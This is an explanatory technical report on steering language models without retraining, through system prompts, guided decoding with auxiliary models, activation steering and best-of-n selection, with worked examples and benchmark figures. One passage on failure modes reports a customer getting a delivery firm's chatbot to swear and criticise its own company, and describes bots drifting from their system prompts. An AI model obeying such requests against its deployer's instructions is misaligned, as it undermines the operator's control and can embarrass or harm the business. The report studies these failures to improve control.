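# Steering language models with auxiliary models and system prompts, and why steering can fail

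## What does it mean to steer a model that is already trained?

Steering a language model means making some of its outputs more likely and others less likely after training, without changing its weights (the billions of numbers set during training). The two main tools are auxiliary models and system prompts. An auxiliary model is a second model whose scores or probabilities are used to change, choose or block the output of the model being steered, which this report calls the base model. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation and that is meant to govern all of it. Developers can use either tool without retraining the base model, but the steering isn't guaranteed to work.

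A delivery company, for example, might use a general-purpose model to answer customers on its website, and need it to stay polite and discuss only parcels. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes these two demands in general terms as policies, which developers write to define which questions a bot may answer, and response styles, which they write to set its tone. The underlying model has no such limits of its own. When a reporter for The Information asked the website chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people, it recommended two to three bottles. The restaurant chain Chipotle had to restrict a bot that answered coding questions, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

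### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it is mostly a whole word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", then "the" comes next with probability 0.77. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 draws, and each one depends on all the earlier ones.

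The network does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v, the formula is

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them add up to one. Only differences between logits count, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, while adding δ to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each other token by e^δ. Suppose the parcel bot is about to begin a reply, and the only serious candidates are "Look" with a logit of 2 and "Sorry" with a logit of 1. The softmax gives "Look" 73% and "Sorry" 27%. Add 1.5 to the logit of "Sorry" and it rises to 62%, with no change to any weight.

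Because of the random draw, a service bot isn't guaranteed to stay on its subject, as *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) points out with the example of a customer who interrupts a refund request to ask for help ordering a pizza. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The bot will then give the same reply every time, but that reply may well still be about pizza.

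While it writes, a model can use only what training left in its weights and what fits in its context window. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and gives a maximum of one million tokens for several Claude models. The parcel bot's window holds the system prompt and every message and reply so far, so the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Instructions of 500 tokens are 1% of the text once the conversation reaches 50,000 tokens. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, which matters for steering by prompt because the system prompt exists only in the window.

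### Training and steering

A base model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining alone makes prompts work to some degree. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training text is full of questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question. But other continuations are also probable, and a base model often continues the prompt as if it were a page of prose. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute misleading test scores to this tendency.

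Developers therefore put the model through post-training. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this mainly into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, where training raises the probability of answers that earn a high score. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. All three methods change the model's weights. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) uses the term more broadly, including methods that only use more computation when the model answers.

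Steering, as used here, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The methods still depend on training, because an auxiliary model usually has to learn its scores from data, and a system prompt has more effect on a model that developers have trained to follow instructions.

### Where steering can act

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit from IBM Research, sorts steering methods by the part of the model they act on: the input, the weights or architecture, the internal states, or the output. If we set aside the weights and architecture and divide the output into tokens and whole answers, there are four places to steer a trained model: the input, the internal states, the tokens, and the whole answers.

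The simplest way to steer a trained model is through its prompt. A parcel company, for example, might write "Be polite and discuss only deliveries", which the chat software passes to the model separately from the customer's messages. This control is indirect because the instruction only changes the model's input, and nothing checks whether the output complies.

Steering can also act later, on the next-token probabilities. In guided decoding, an auxiliary model adjusts these probabilities at each step. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) adjusts them without an auxiliary model. It uses token counts to find which tokens are typical of polite text. At each step, it then takes the base model's likeliest candidates and adds a fixed amount to the logits of the most typical ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, 77% of the outputs had the requested level of politeness,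 against 57% when the researchers only asked for it in a prompt. The comparison favors their method because they used versions of the model without instruction training, on which prompts have little effect.

A company can also steer the output after the model has finished generating. It can sample several answers and keep the one an auxiliary model scores highest (best-of-n), or block an answer that fails a check. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes methods that select among finished responses from those that alter token probabilities during generation.

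The remaining place to steer a model is inside the network, where activation steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In one method that Miehling and colleagues demonstrate, the developer collects pairs of answers, one that flatters the user's opinion and one that does not. The developer then averages the difference between the activations the two kinds of answer produce, and subtracts that average from the model's activations while it writes. In the example they give, the unsteered model sided with the user, and the steered one gave a more balanced reply.

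Steering through the prompt, the activations or the logits is related, because a prompt changes the activations and the activations determine the logits. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a form of activation steering. In this view, a prompt acts strongly at some token positions and hardly at all at others, a pattern that the popular activation methods do not reproduce. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector u to the last internal state before the output layer, which shifts the logits by exactly Wu, where W is the weight matrix of that layer.

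### The common target

The company wants steering to make its bot more polite without otherwise changing it. A bot that answers "Thank you for your kind message" to every question is polite but useless. The company therefore needs a measure of how much steering has changed the bot.

The usual measure is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Draw many outputs from the steered model, take for each one the logarithm of its probability under the steered model divided by its probability under the base model, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part. Say the base model answers an angry customer politely 80% of the time and rudely 20%, and steering shifts this to 90% and 10%. Then the divergence is

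0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037.

A bot that is always polite would have a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.223. The order of comparison matters. If the base model were never rude and the steered one were rude once in a thousand replies, the divergence would be infinite, because the base model gave rude replies zero probability.

Now let r(x,y) be a score for answer y to prompt x, and p(y|x) the base model's probability of that answer. The aim is a new distribution with a high average score and a small divergence, so one maximises the average of r minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The number β is the price of moving away. The solution is

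p\*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to": divide by the sum over all answers, Z, and the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For any distribution q, the quantity to maximise equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from p\*. The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest, at zero, exactly when q is p\*. This is the tilted distribution, the base model leaning toward high scores. Entesari and colleagues write λ for β, while Wang and colleagues and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) multiply the reward by β instead of dividing, so that a large β in their formulas means strong steering.

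For the angry customer, with a score of 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one, the formula gives:

| β | Polite | Rude | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.6% | 18.4% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.124 |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.200 |

Under the formula, two answers with the same score keep their relative odds, so the tilt doesn't change traits the score doesn't measure, unless they correlate with what it does measure. An answer that the base model would never give stays impossible. The probability of the rude reply never reaches zero, however small β becomes, so a company that needs to rule it out also has to block outputs.

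*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s, and to a 2022 observation that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has this same optimum. Such training moves the weights toward the target, while steering tries to sample from the target with the weights fixed. Exact sampling is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Wang and colleagues avoid computing Z by repeatedly revising an answer. Their program cuts the answer at a random point, has the base model rewrite the rest, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. If the new version scores lower, the program keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, this raised the score of a Qwen3 model with no post-training from 8.8 to 44.5. Other methods cannot reach the target even in principle.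 Entesari and colleagues note that the vectors they add can produce only some distributions, which generally do not include p\*.

A system prompt has no explicit r or β, so the formula describes it only loosely. We can still ask how much the wanted attribute increased and how much else changed. The quality of the target also depends on how well the score r measures the wanted attribute. If r only counts apologies, a strongly tilted parcel bot will apologise over and over.

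### Four kinds of failure

When a steered bot misbehaves, the cause may be any of four things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The model may never follow the instruction. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 specialised bots, each with its permitted and forbidden subjects, and then asked them plain exam questions from unrelated fields. In English, bots built on three of the more capable open models of 2025 failed to refuse 12.24% of these questions on average, ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 (235B) to about 30% for Llama-3.3 (70B). The much smaller Llama-3.1 (8B) failed to refuse three quarters.

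Another instruction may override the system prompt. In January 2024, TIME reported that a customer had asked the chatbot of the delivery firm DPD to swear at him and criticise the company, and it did both. DPD blamed an error after a system update, so an outsider cannot tell whether the customer's request overrode an instruction to be polite or the update had removed that instruction. A tester with access could find out by running the same system prompt with no competing request, because if the bot still swore, the request was not the cause.

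Drift is a different failure, in which the model follows the instruction at first but departs from it more and more. The parcel bot keeps to deliveries for thirty messages but is giving relationship advice by the sixtieth. Single-question tests can't detect drift. Checking only the sixtieth message isn't enough either, because the instruction may never have worked.

Steering may also do what the developer asked but damage something else. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its "mother". The company attributed this to an effort to make Olive more personable, according to CX Foundation. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, Mistral (24B) refused 99.9% of the plain off-topic questions in English but accepted only 73% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

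In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such damage by asking models to rewrite texts and placing each text in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. A request such as "make this more formal" is an arrow in that space. Moving too far or not far enough along the arrow is miscalibration, and movement at right angles to it is a side effect. They divided the side-effect movement by the total movement, so 0 means no side effects and 1 means that all the movement was a side effect. Llama-3.3 (70B), the best of the Llama models they compared, had a median of 0.718. Rewording the prompt, including telling the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem.

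Stronger steering can produce worse results. Miehling and colleagues increased a small Qwen model's attention to its instructions in steps. Beyond a moderate strength, the quality of its answers fell further, and it also became worse at following the instructions.

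## How does a second model change which words a language model picks?

Guided decoding combines the base model's next-token probabilities with an auxiliary model's scores for the wanted attribute. To do this, most methods published between 2019 and 2024 start from Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new information) or something close to it. They differ in how they obtain the score, which determines what a developer has to train, how much access to the base model they need, and how much they slow down text generation.

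### The rule for combining two models

Suppose a model has written "The courier was" and the developer wants the finished text to be positive. Write s for the text so far, v for a candidate next token, and a for the event that the finished text is positive. The base model supplies P(v | s). The developer needs P(v | s, a), the probability of the token given that the text will turn out positive. By Bayes' rule,

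P(v | s, a) = P(v | s) · P(a | s, v) / P(a | s).

The term P(a | s, v) is the probability that the text ends up positive if v comes next, and a classifier can estimate it. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so we can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to one. Many methods also raise the classifier's term to a power λ, the guidance strength:

P(v | s, a) ∝ P(v | s) · P(a | s, v)^λ.

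With λ = 0 the base model stays as it was, λ = 1 is Bayes' rule exactly, and a larger λ pushes harder than the rule does. Here is the calculation for three candidates:

| Token | Base probability | Classifier score | Steered, λ = 1 | Steered, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| lovely | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

For λ = 1, multiplying each base probability by its score gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum, 0.41, gives the new probabilities. "Fine" and "lovely" tie because "fine" is 1.5 times as likely under the base model, while the classifier's score for "lovely" is 1.5 times as high. For λ = 2, the scores are squared first, so the products are 0.005, 0.108 and 0.162, and "lovely" has the highest probability. The sum 0.41 equals P(a | s), the chance that the text would have ended up positive without steering.

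The method adds λ · ln P(a | s, v) to each candidate's logit. Steering token by token with λ = 1 also gives the right probabilities for whole texts. Each step multiplies the base probability by P(a | s, v) / P(a | s), and the numerator of one step is the denominator of the next, so everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator. The result is the tilted distribution, with ln P(a | text) as the score and β = 1. For other values of λ, the terms no longer cancel, and steering token by token only approximates the tilted distribution. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) kept λ at 1 for a similar reason, noting that a multiplier is trivial to add but departs from Bayes' rule.

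### Judging a text that isn't finished

An ordinary classifier learns from complete texts, while guided decoding needs a judgment in the middle of a sentence. In 2019, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, looked only one token ahead and used the classifier to change the base model's internal states. Their method, PPLM, works as follows at each token:

1. The base model processes the text so far and stores numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, on which its later predictions depend.
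2. The attribute model estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute.
3. The software computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the stored numbers so that this estimate rises fastest.
4. It shifts the numbers a little in that direction, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and has the base model compute new next-token probabilities from the result.

These shifts soon produce unnatural text if nothing limits them. PPLM therefore penalizes KL divergence from the unsteered model and mixes the new probabilities with the original ones before sampling. The attribute model can be tiny. Dathathri and colleagues used a list of words for topics, which required no training. For sentiment, they trained a single layer with about a thousand parameters on top of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2.

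They tested the method on 420 passages covering seven topics, and human annotators judged 46.9% of the steered passages to be on topic, compared with 11.1% without steering. Drawing several unsteered passages and keeping the best reached only 15.8%, because few of them were on topic. For sentiment, selection alone raised accuracy from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly more than the gradients did, and the two together reached 73.7%. When openings named an ethnic or religious group, toxic output fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

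PPLM is slow and needs full access to the base model, including its gradients. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, needs only the output logits and applies the formula above directly. The hard part is training a classifier to predict the label of a finished text from its first few words. To do this, Yang and Klein took finished texts with known labels, cut each one after every token, and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. A formal letter of 50 tokens thus yields 50 training examples labeled "formal".

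In their first experiment, the program received the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write a second line that rhymed, had ten syllables in the right meter, and ended a sentence. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the program could have written "clear" next, two syllables too early. Instead it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Classifying only the text already written would have given no reason to favor "pretty".

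An automatic checker accepted 44% of FUDGE's lines, 21% of those from a version of GPT-2 with extra training on the task, and none from PPLM or plain GPT-2. The checker was strict and accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. On the topic task that Dathathri and colleagues had designed, human evaluators judged 74% of FUDGE's passages and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic. FUDGE produced the 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

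FUDGE saves time by using a small classifier and scoring only the 200 tokens that are most likely under the base model. A developer can also combine attributes by adding their log-probabilities to the logits, if the attributes are roughly independent. For the couplets, Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for meter, rhyme and the end of the sentence. However, FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, because the classifier's estimates are approximate and the best token may not be among the 200.

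In a third experiment, on translating informal Spanish into formal English, FUDGE raised the average formality score only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 1. The translations also came slightly closer to the human reference versions, with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, rising from 17.0 to 18.0. Yang and Klein also tried a separate model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style. This raised the formality score to 0.96, but BLEU dropped to 7.9 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

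### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

A small classifier can score 200 candidates quickly, but a large one takes much longer to score a full vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, because it has to process the text again for each candidate. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) avoided this repetition in *GeDi* by using a language model as the classifier. They trained it on texts that each began with a label, such as "positive" or "negative", so that it learned to predict the next token under either label. Like any language model, it returns probabilities for all tokens in one pass, so it can score the whole vocabulary in two passes, one per label.

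In their example, the text so far is "The party was". The next token "amazing" has a probability of 0.09 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative label. If the labels are equally common and the earlier words are equally likely under both, Bayes' rule gives "amazing" a score of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The word "cinematic" is equally likely under both labels, so its score is 0.5, which gives no reason to favor or avoid it.

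The labeled model for sentiment was trained on film reviews. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from it, it tended to continue the openings of books as film reviews. They could control sentiment on many other subjects by using the same model only to guide GPT-2, because comparing the labels cancels out what positive and negative reviews have in common, such as the word "cinematic".

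The full formula compares the probability of the whole text under each label, so small differences compound over longer texts. If each of 200 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under the positive label, the odds in favor of "positive" reach about 190 million to one. Almost any next token then gets a score near 1, so the scores no longer help choose between them. Krause and colleagues corrected for this by taking the t-th root of the probabilities, where t is the number of tokens so far. They also set the guidance strength above 1 and removed some of the lowest-scoring tokens.

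GeDi's auxiliary model had 345 million parameters and guided a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. On one graphics card, the unsteered model took 0.060 seconds per token and the steered one took 0.095. PPLM, with ten updates per token, took 3.116 seconds, so GeDi was over 30 times faster.

### Adding the difference between two models

DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) presented in *DEXPERTS*, uses two auxiliary language models. One of them, the expert, learns from text with the wanted attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, from text with the unwanted one. If z(v) is the base model's logit for token v, and z⁺(v) and z⁻(v) are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the steered logit is

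z(v) + α · (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)).

The number α is the guidance strength. A token becomes more likely if the expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is high compared with the same difference for other tokens. Before this adjustment, the software discards tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, so the two small models can't bring back a word that makes no sense in context.

The formula multiplies each base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert. If the two models have learned their texts perfectly, Bayes' rule makes this ratio proportional to the odds of the attribute, P(a | s, v) / (1 − P(a | s, v)). In the courier example, the scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 1 to 9, 3 to 2 and 9 to 1. With α = 1, "awful", "fine" and "lovely" then get probabilities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78. This is much stronger steering than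 the classifier produces at λ = 1, where the probabilities are 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. Odds also magnify differences between high scores. A token scoring 0.99 has only 1.1 times the score of one scoring 0.9, but 11 times the odds. The same guidance strength can therefore produce quite different amounts of steering in two methods.

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless openings and generated 25 short continuations for each. An automated toxicity classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the openings without steering, 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with DExperts. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the openings, and the figure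 was 51.8%. In comparisons with each other method, human raters more often judged the DExperts text less toxic, but the margin over plain GPT-2 was only 10%.

The auxiliary models could be much smaller than the base model. When both were the smallest GPT-2, 11.8% of openings had a toxic continuation, a little less than with the large ones. They also needed little training data. With about 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of training, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 without access to its weights. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, and reweighting those lowered the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

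*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) used the same subtraction to transfer the effects of general training, such as tuning a model to act as an assistant. The software subtracts a small untuned model's predictions from those of its tuned version. The difference reflects what the tuning changed, and the software adds it to the predictions of a large untuned model. In the main experiment, the large model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the two small models had 7 billion each. The combination closed 88% of the gap between the large untuned model and its own chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Running both small models for each token adds roughly a fifth to the computation.

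Proxy-tuning also worked for adapting a model to code, for question answering and mathematics, and for adding knowledge of recent events to GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. Classifier-free guidance, a related method, uses the difference between a single model's predictions with and without the instruction.

### Predicting the score of the finished answer

A classifier gives the probability of a yes-or-no attribute, but a developer may want to maximize a score on a scale, such as a reward model's rating of helpfulness. The auxiliary model then needs to be a value function, which takes the unfinished text and predicts the average score it will get if the base model finishes it by itself. If positive texts score 1 and all others score 0, that average is P(a | s, v), so the classifier in Bayes' rule is a simple value function.

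NADO ("neurally-decomposed oracle") learns such a function for rules that a program can check only once the text is finished, such as whether a sentence contains every keyword in a set. Meng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, had the base model write many sentences, checked each one, and trained an auxiliary model to predict the result from every unfinished version, without human labels. If R(s) is the predicted chance that a text beginning with s will pass the check, and R(s, v) is that chance after adding token v, NADO multiplies the base model's probability of v by R(s, v) / R(s).

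If the values of R are correct, their average over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, equals the value before that token is chosen. In the courier example, the scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have a weighted average of 0.41, so an auxiliary model that gives those scores but predicts 0.7 at "The courier was" is inconsistent. Meng and colleagues penalized such inconsistencies during training and proved that consistency lowers the upper limit on the steered model's KL divergence from the ideal steered model. If every estimate is within a factor of 1.1 of the true value, the limit for a 200-token text is about 38, because errors can accumulate from token to token. If the estimates are also consistent, the limit is 0.19 for a text of any length.

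In one test, GPT-2 Large had to write a sentence from a set of keywords. With the keywords in its input, it used 87.0% of them, and NADO raised this to 97.1%. Meng and colleagues also tested a base model that did not receive the keywords, so its only information about them came from NADO's guidance. NADO raised its coverage from 8.5% to 96.1%. Training was harder in this case because the base model produced very few successful examples. The researchers therefore drew more samples with the help of a partly trained auxiliary model, and weighted them to correct for its influence.

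Meng and colleagues also repeated the formal-translation experiment, starting from the same formality classifier. NADO reached a BLEU score of about 21, against 18 for FUDGE, and a slightly higher formality score (0.54 against 0.51). They conjecture that the difference comes from the training text. NADO learned from the base model's own translations, whereas FUDGE's classifier had learned from an outside collection of formal and informal sentences, so its estimates did not describe how the base model would continue a translation. This criticism doesn't apply to Yang and Klein's couplet and topic experiments, because they trained those classifiers on text from GPT-2.

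*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about training text in a more general setting, with any numerical reward. Its result about FUDGE is theoretical: if the training texts are samples from the base model, a FUDGE-style scorer solves the underlying problem of raising the reward while staying close to that model. The paper describes two ways to train such a scorer:

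- The base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from each unfinished version.
- The scorer learns to make each estimate match the average of its own estimates one token later, and only the last estimate has to match the actual score. The idea comes from DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm of 2013.

DQN-style training can use texts from any source, with the rewards computed in advance, but it requires the base model's probabilities at every step to compute the averages. Once the scorer is trained, the software can use it much like a classifier. It multiplies the scorer's estimate for each candidate by the guidance strength and adds the result to the candidate's logit.

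Value functions can also be slow, because many of them score one candidate at a time. RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023) needs 20 passes through its reward model to compare 20 candidates. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *ARM*, reduced this to a single pass. Their model predicts a score for the text so far and how much each token in the vocabulary would change it. When trained to imitate RAD's scores, it balanced low toxicity and fluency about as well as RAD. A version trained only on labeled texts did slightly worse when they pushed toxicity very low. GeDi and DExperts are also fast, but they tended to produce less fluent text than RAD. Troshin and colleagues' explanation is that the auxiliary models in those methods learn to predict words, which may interfere with learning to judge the attribute.

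### What each method requires

The following table compares the methods by what a developer has to provide.

| Method | What must be trained | Access to the base model | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Nothing for a word list, otherwise one small layer | Internal states and gradients | 3 to 10 rounds of forward and backward passes |
| FUDGE | Small classifier on unfinished texts | Output logits | Classifier runs on up to 200 candidates |
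| GeDi | Language model on labeled texts | Next-token probabilities | Two parallel passes through the auxiliary model |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert language models | Logits, or probabilities of the likeliest tokens | One pass through each |
| Proxy-tuning | Small tuned model, unless one already exists | Next-token predictions | Two passes through small models |
| NADO | Success predictor on the base model's own texts | Samples and next-token probabilities | One pass, at most doubling the total time |
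| Controlled Decoding | Value function for a chosen reward | Samples or probabilities in training, next-token probabilities in use | Depends on the scorer, from one pass in all to one per candidate |

The methods after PPLM don't need the base model's weights, but they all require access to its next-token probabilities and the ability to change them. A company whose supplier returns only finished text can't use them. The auxiliary model must also divide text into the same tokens as the base model, or the two sets of scores won't match up. Yang and Klein saw it as an advantage of FUDGE that a developer can keep the classifier and replace the base model with a newer one that uses the same tokens.

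### Compared with plain prompting

Most of these experiments compared the methods with each other, using base models such as GPT-2 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. A comparison with prompting is more useful to a company that could simply write "be polite" in a prompt. In 2026, An and colleagues compared their own method, which adds a fixed amount to the logits of typical tokens, with a prompt, GeDi and DExperts.

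The models had to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, rewrite Wikipedia editors' requests to be polite, neutral or impolite, and continue texts in a toxic or non-toxic way. GPT-4o judged which category each output belonged to. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the requested category, with separate results for the Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters where available.

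| Task | Prompt | GeDi | DExperts | Token scores (An and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, 8B | 37.1 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 84.5 |
| Reading level, 1B | 28.9 | 37.7 | 15.6 | 71.1 |
| Politeness, 8B | 56.7 | 22.1 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| Politeness, 1B | 49.5 | 15.6 | 71.4 | 79.2 |
| Toxicity | 50.3 | 52.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

Neither older method consistently beat the prompt. DExperts was 12 to 22 points better on politeness but worse on reading level. GeDi was somewhat better on reading level, but on politeness it fell below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common categories. The other reading-level statistics for DExperts, including a chance-corrected agreement of exactly zero, match what would result if the judge put every output at the same level. DExperts may suit that task badly because it contrasts a wanted style with an unwanted one, and an intermediate level has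 no obvious opposite.

Half of the toxicity task was to write toxic text on request. The prompted model produced toxic text in only 0.5% of the cases where it was supposed to, and never where it wasn't. That counts as a failure of control in this test, but it would suit a company that only wants to avoid toxicity. DExperts also scored slightly higher than the token-score method on F1 (0.585 against 0.552), which takes account of how many of the requested toxic texts a method produces.

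The Llama models had no instruction training, so we can't tell from these results whether GeDi or DExperts would improve on a prompt given to a modern assistant. The choice of judge seems to matter less. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the token-score method 85.2% on reading level, almost the same score as GPT-4o gave it. Three human annotators gave lower scores, recognizing the intended level in 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate and 73% of the advanced ones.

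Surprisingly, a table of word counts did better than trained auxiliary models, even though a similar method had worked poorly for Yang and Klein in 2021. They added a fixed amount to the logit of every word on a topic list, and GPT-2 often just repeated the listed words. An and colleagues added their bonus of 1.5 only to tokens in the more typical half of the base model's 100 most likely tokens, so the favored tokens usually made sense in context. Shuffling the scores among the tokens, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 points. Using the scores for advanced texts to steer toward elementary ones lowered it from 91.7% to 9.5%.

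## How are auxiliary models used to judge whole requests and answers?

A developer can have an auxiliary model judge complete texts without changing the next-token probabilities. The auxiliary model can rank several answers or decide whether to block a request or answer. In their simplest form, both methods work even if the developer's supplier returns only finished text.

### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the base model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the parcel bot's replies to angry customers contain an apology, and the reward model always recognizes one. The probability that 16 replies all lack an apology is 0.9^16, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, at least one reply contains an apology that the reward model can recognize.

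| Answers sampled (n) | Success if 10% of answers have the attribute | Success if 1% have it | Upper limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 3.17 |

The last column is calculated from the formula ln n − (n−1)/n. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw with no ties, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For an answer at position u to win, the other n−1 must all score lower, so best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as the base model does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

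Ties make the divergence smaller. If every apology scores 1, every other reply scores 0, and the software breaks ties at random, the divergence for n = 16 is about 1.42. Here best-of-16 matches the tilted distribution exactly, with β ≈ 0.27, because it raises the probability of every apology by one factor and lowers that of every other reply by another. With finer scores, the match is only approximate. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-n asymptotically maximizes the same combination of reward and KL penalty.

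The compute required is proportional to n, while the limit on the divergence grows only logarithmically. Going from 16 answers to 64 quadruples the compute and raises the limit by about 1.3. Rare attributes also require many samples. If only 1% of answers have the attribute, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one that does. In practice the scorer is never perfect, and a larger n makes it more likely that the selected answer is one whose score is too high.

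### Using the scores to sample again

Best-of-n draws its answers independently, so a good answer has no influence on the next. The energy-based decoding of Wang and colleagues instead builds on earlier text by repeatedly rewriting the end of an answer. It generates four complete answers, takes the one with the highest score, and tries 12 times to revise it. It keeps a revision that scores d standard deviations lower with probability exp(−3.5d), which is about 50% for d = 0.2 and 3% for d = 1. The standard deviation is calculated from the scores of the four initial answers.

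Because this method sometimes accepts worse revisions, it samples from the tilted distribution instead of only searching for the highest score. The acceptance rule doesn't include the base model's probabilities because the base model generates each new ending, so its more probable endings already come up more often. Sampling would become exact only after an unlimited number of revisions, so 12 revisions give an approximation.

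Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2026 on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no post-training. It improved on ordinary sampling in all six benchmarks. Besides the large gain on AlpacaEval, it raised the share of Math500 mathematics problems that Olmo-3 solved from 36.6% to 70.4%. Llama-3 only went from 1.6% to 4.2%, so the method does little when the base model rarely produces a good solution. It is also slow, with Qwen3 taking 128 seconds instead of 12 for questions with a checkable answer and 415 seconds instead of 21 for open-ended ones.

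The experiments compared energy-based decoding with ordinary sampling and Power Sampling, which uses no reward model. They did not include best-of-16, which would have scored the same number of answers, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from revising answers and how much from using a reward model.

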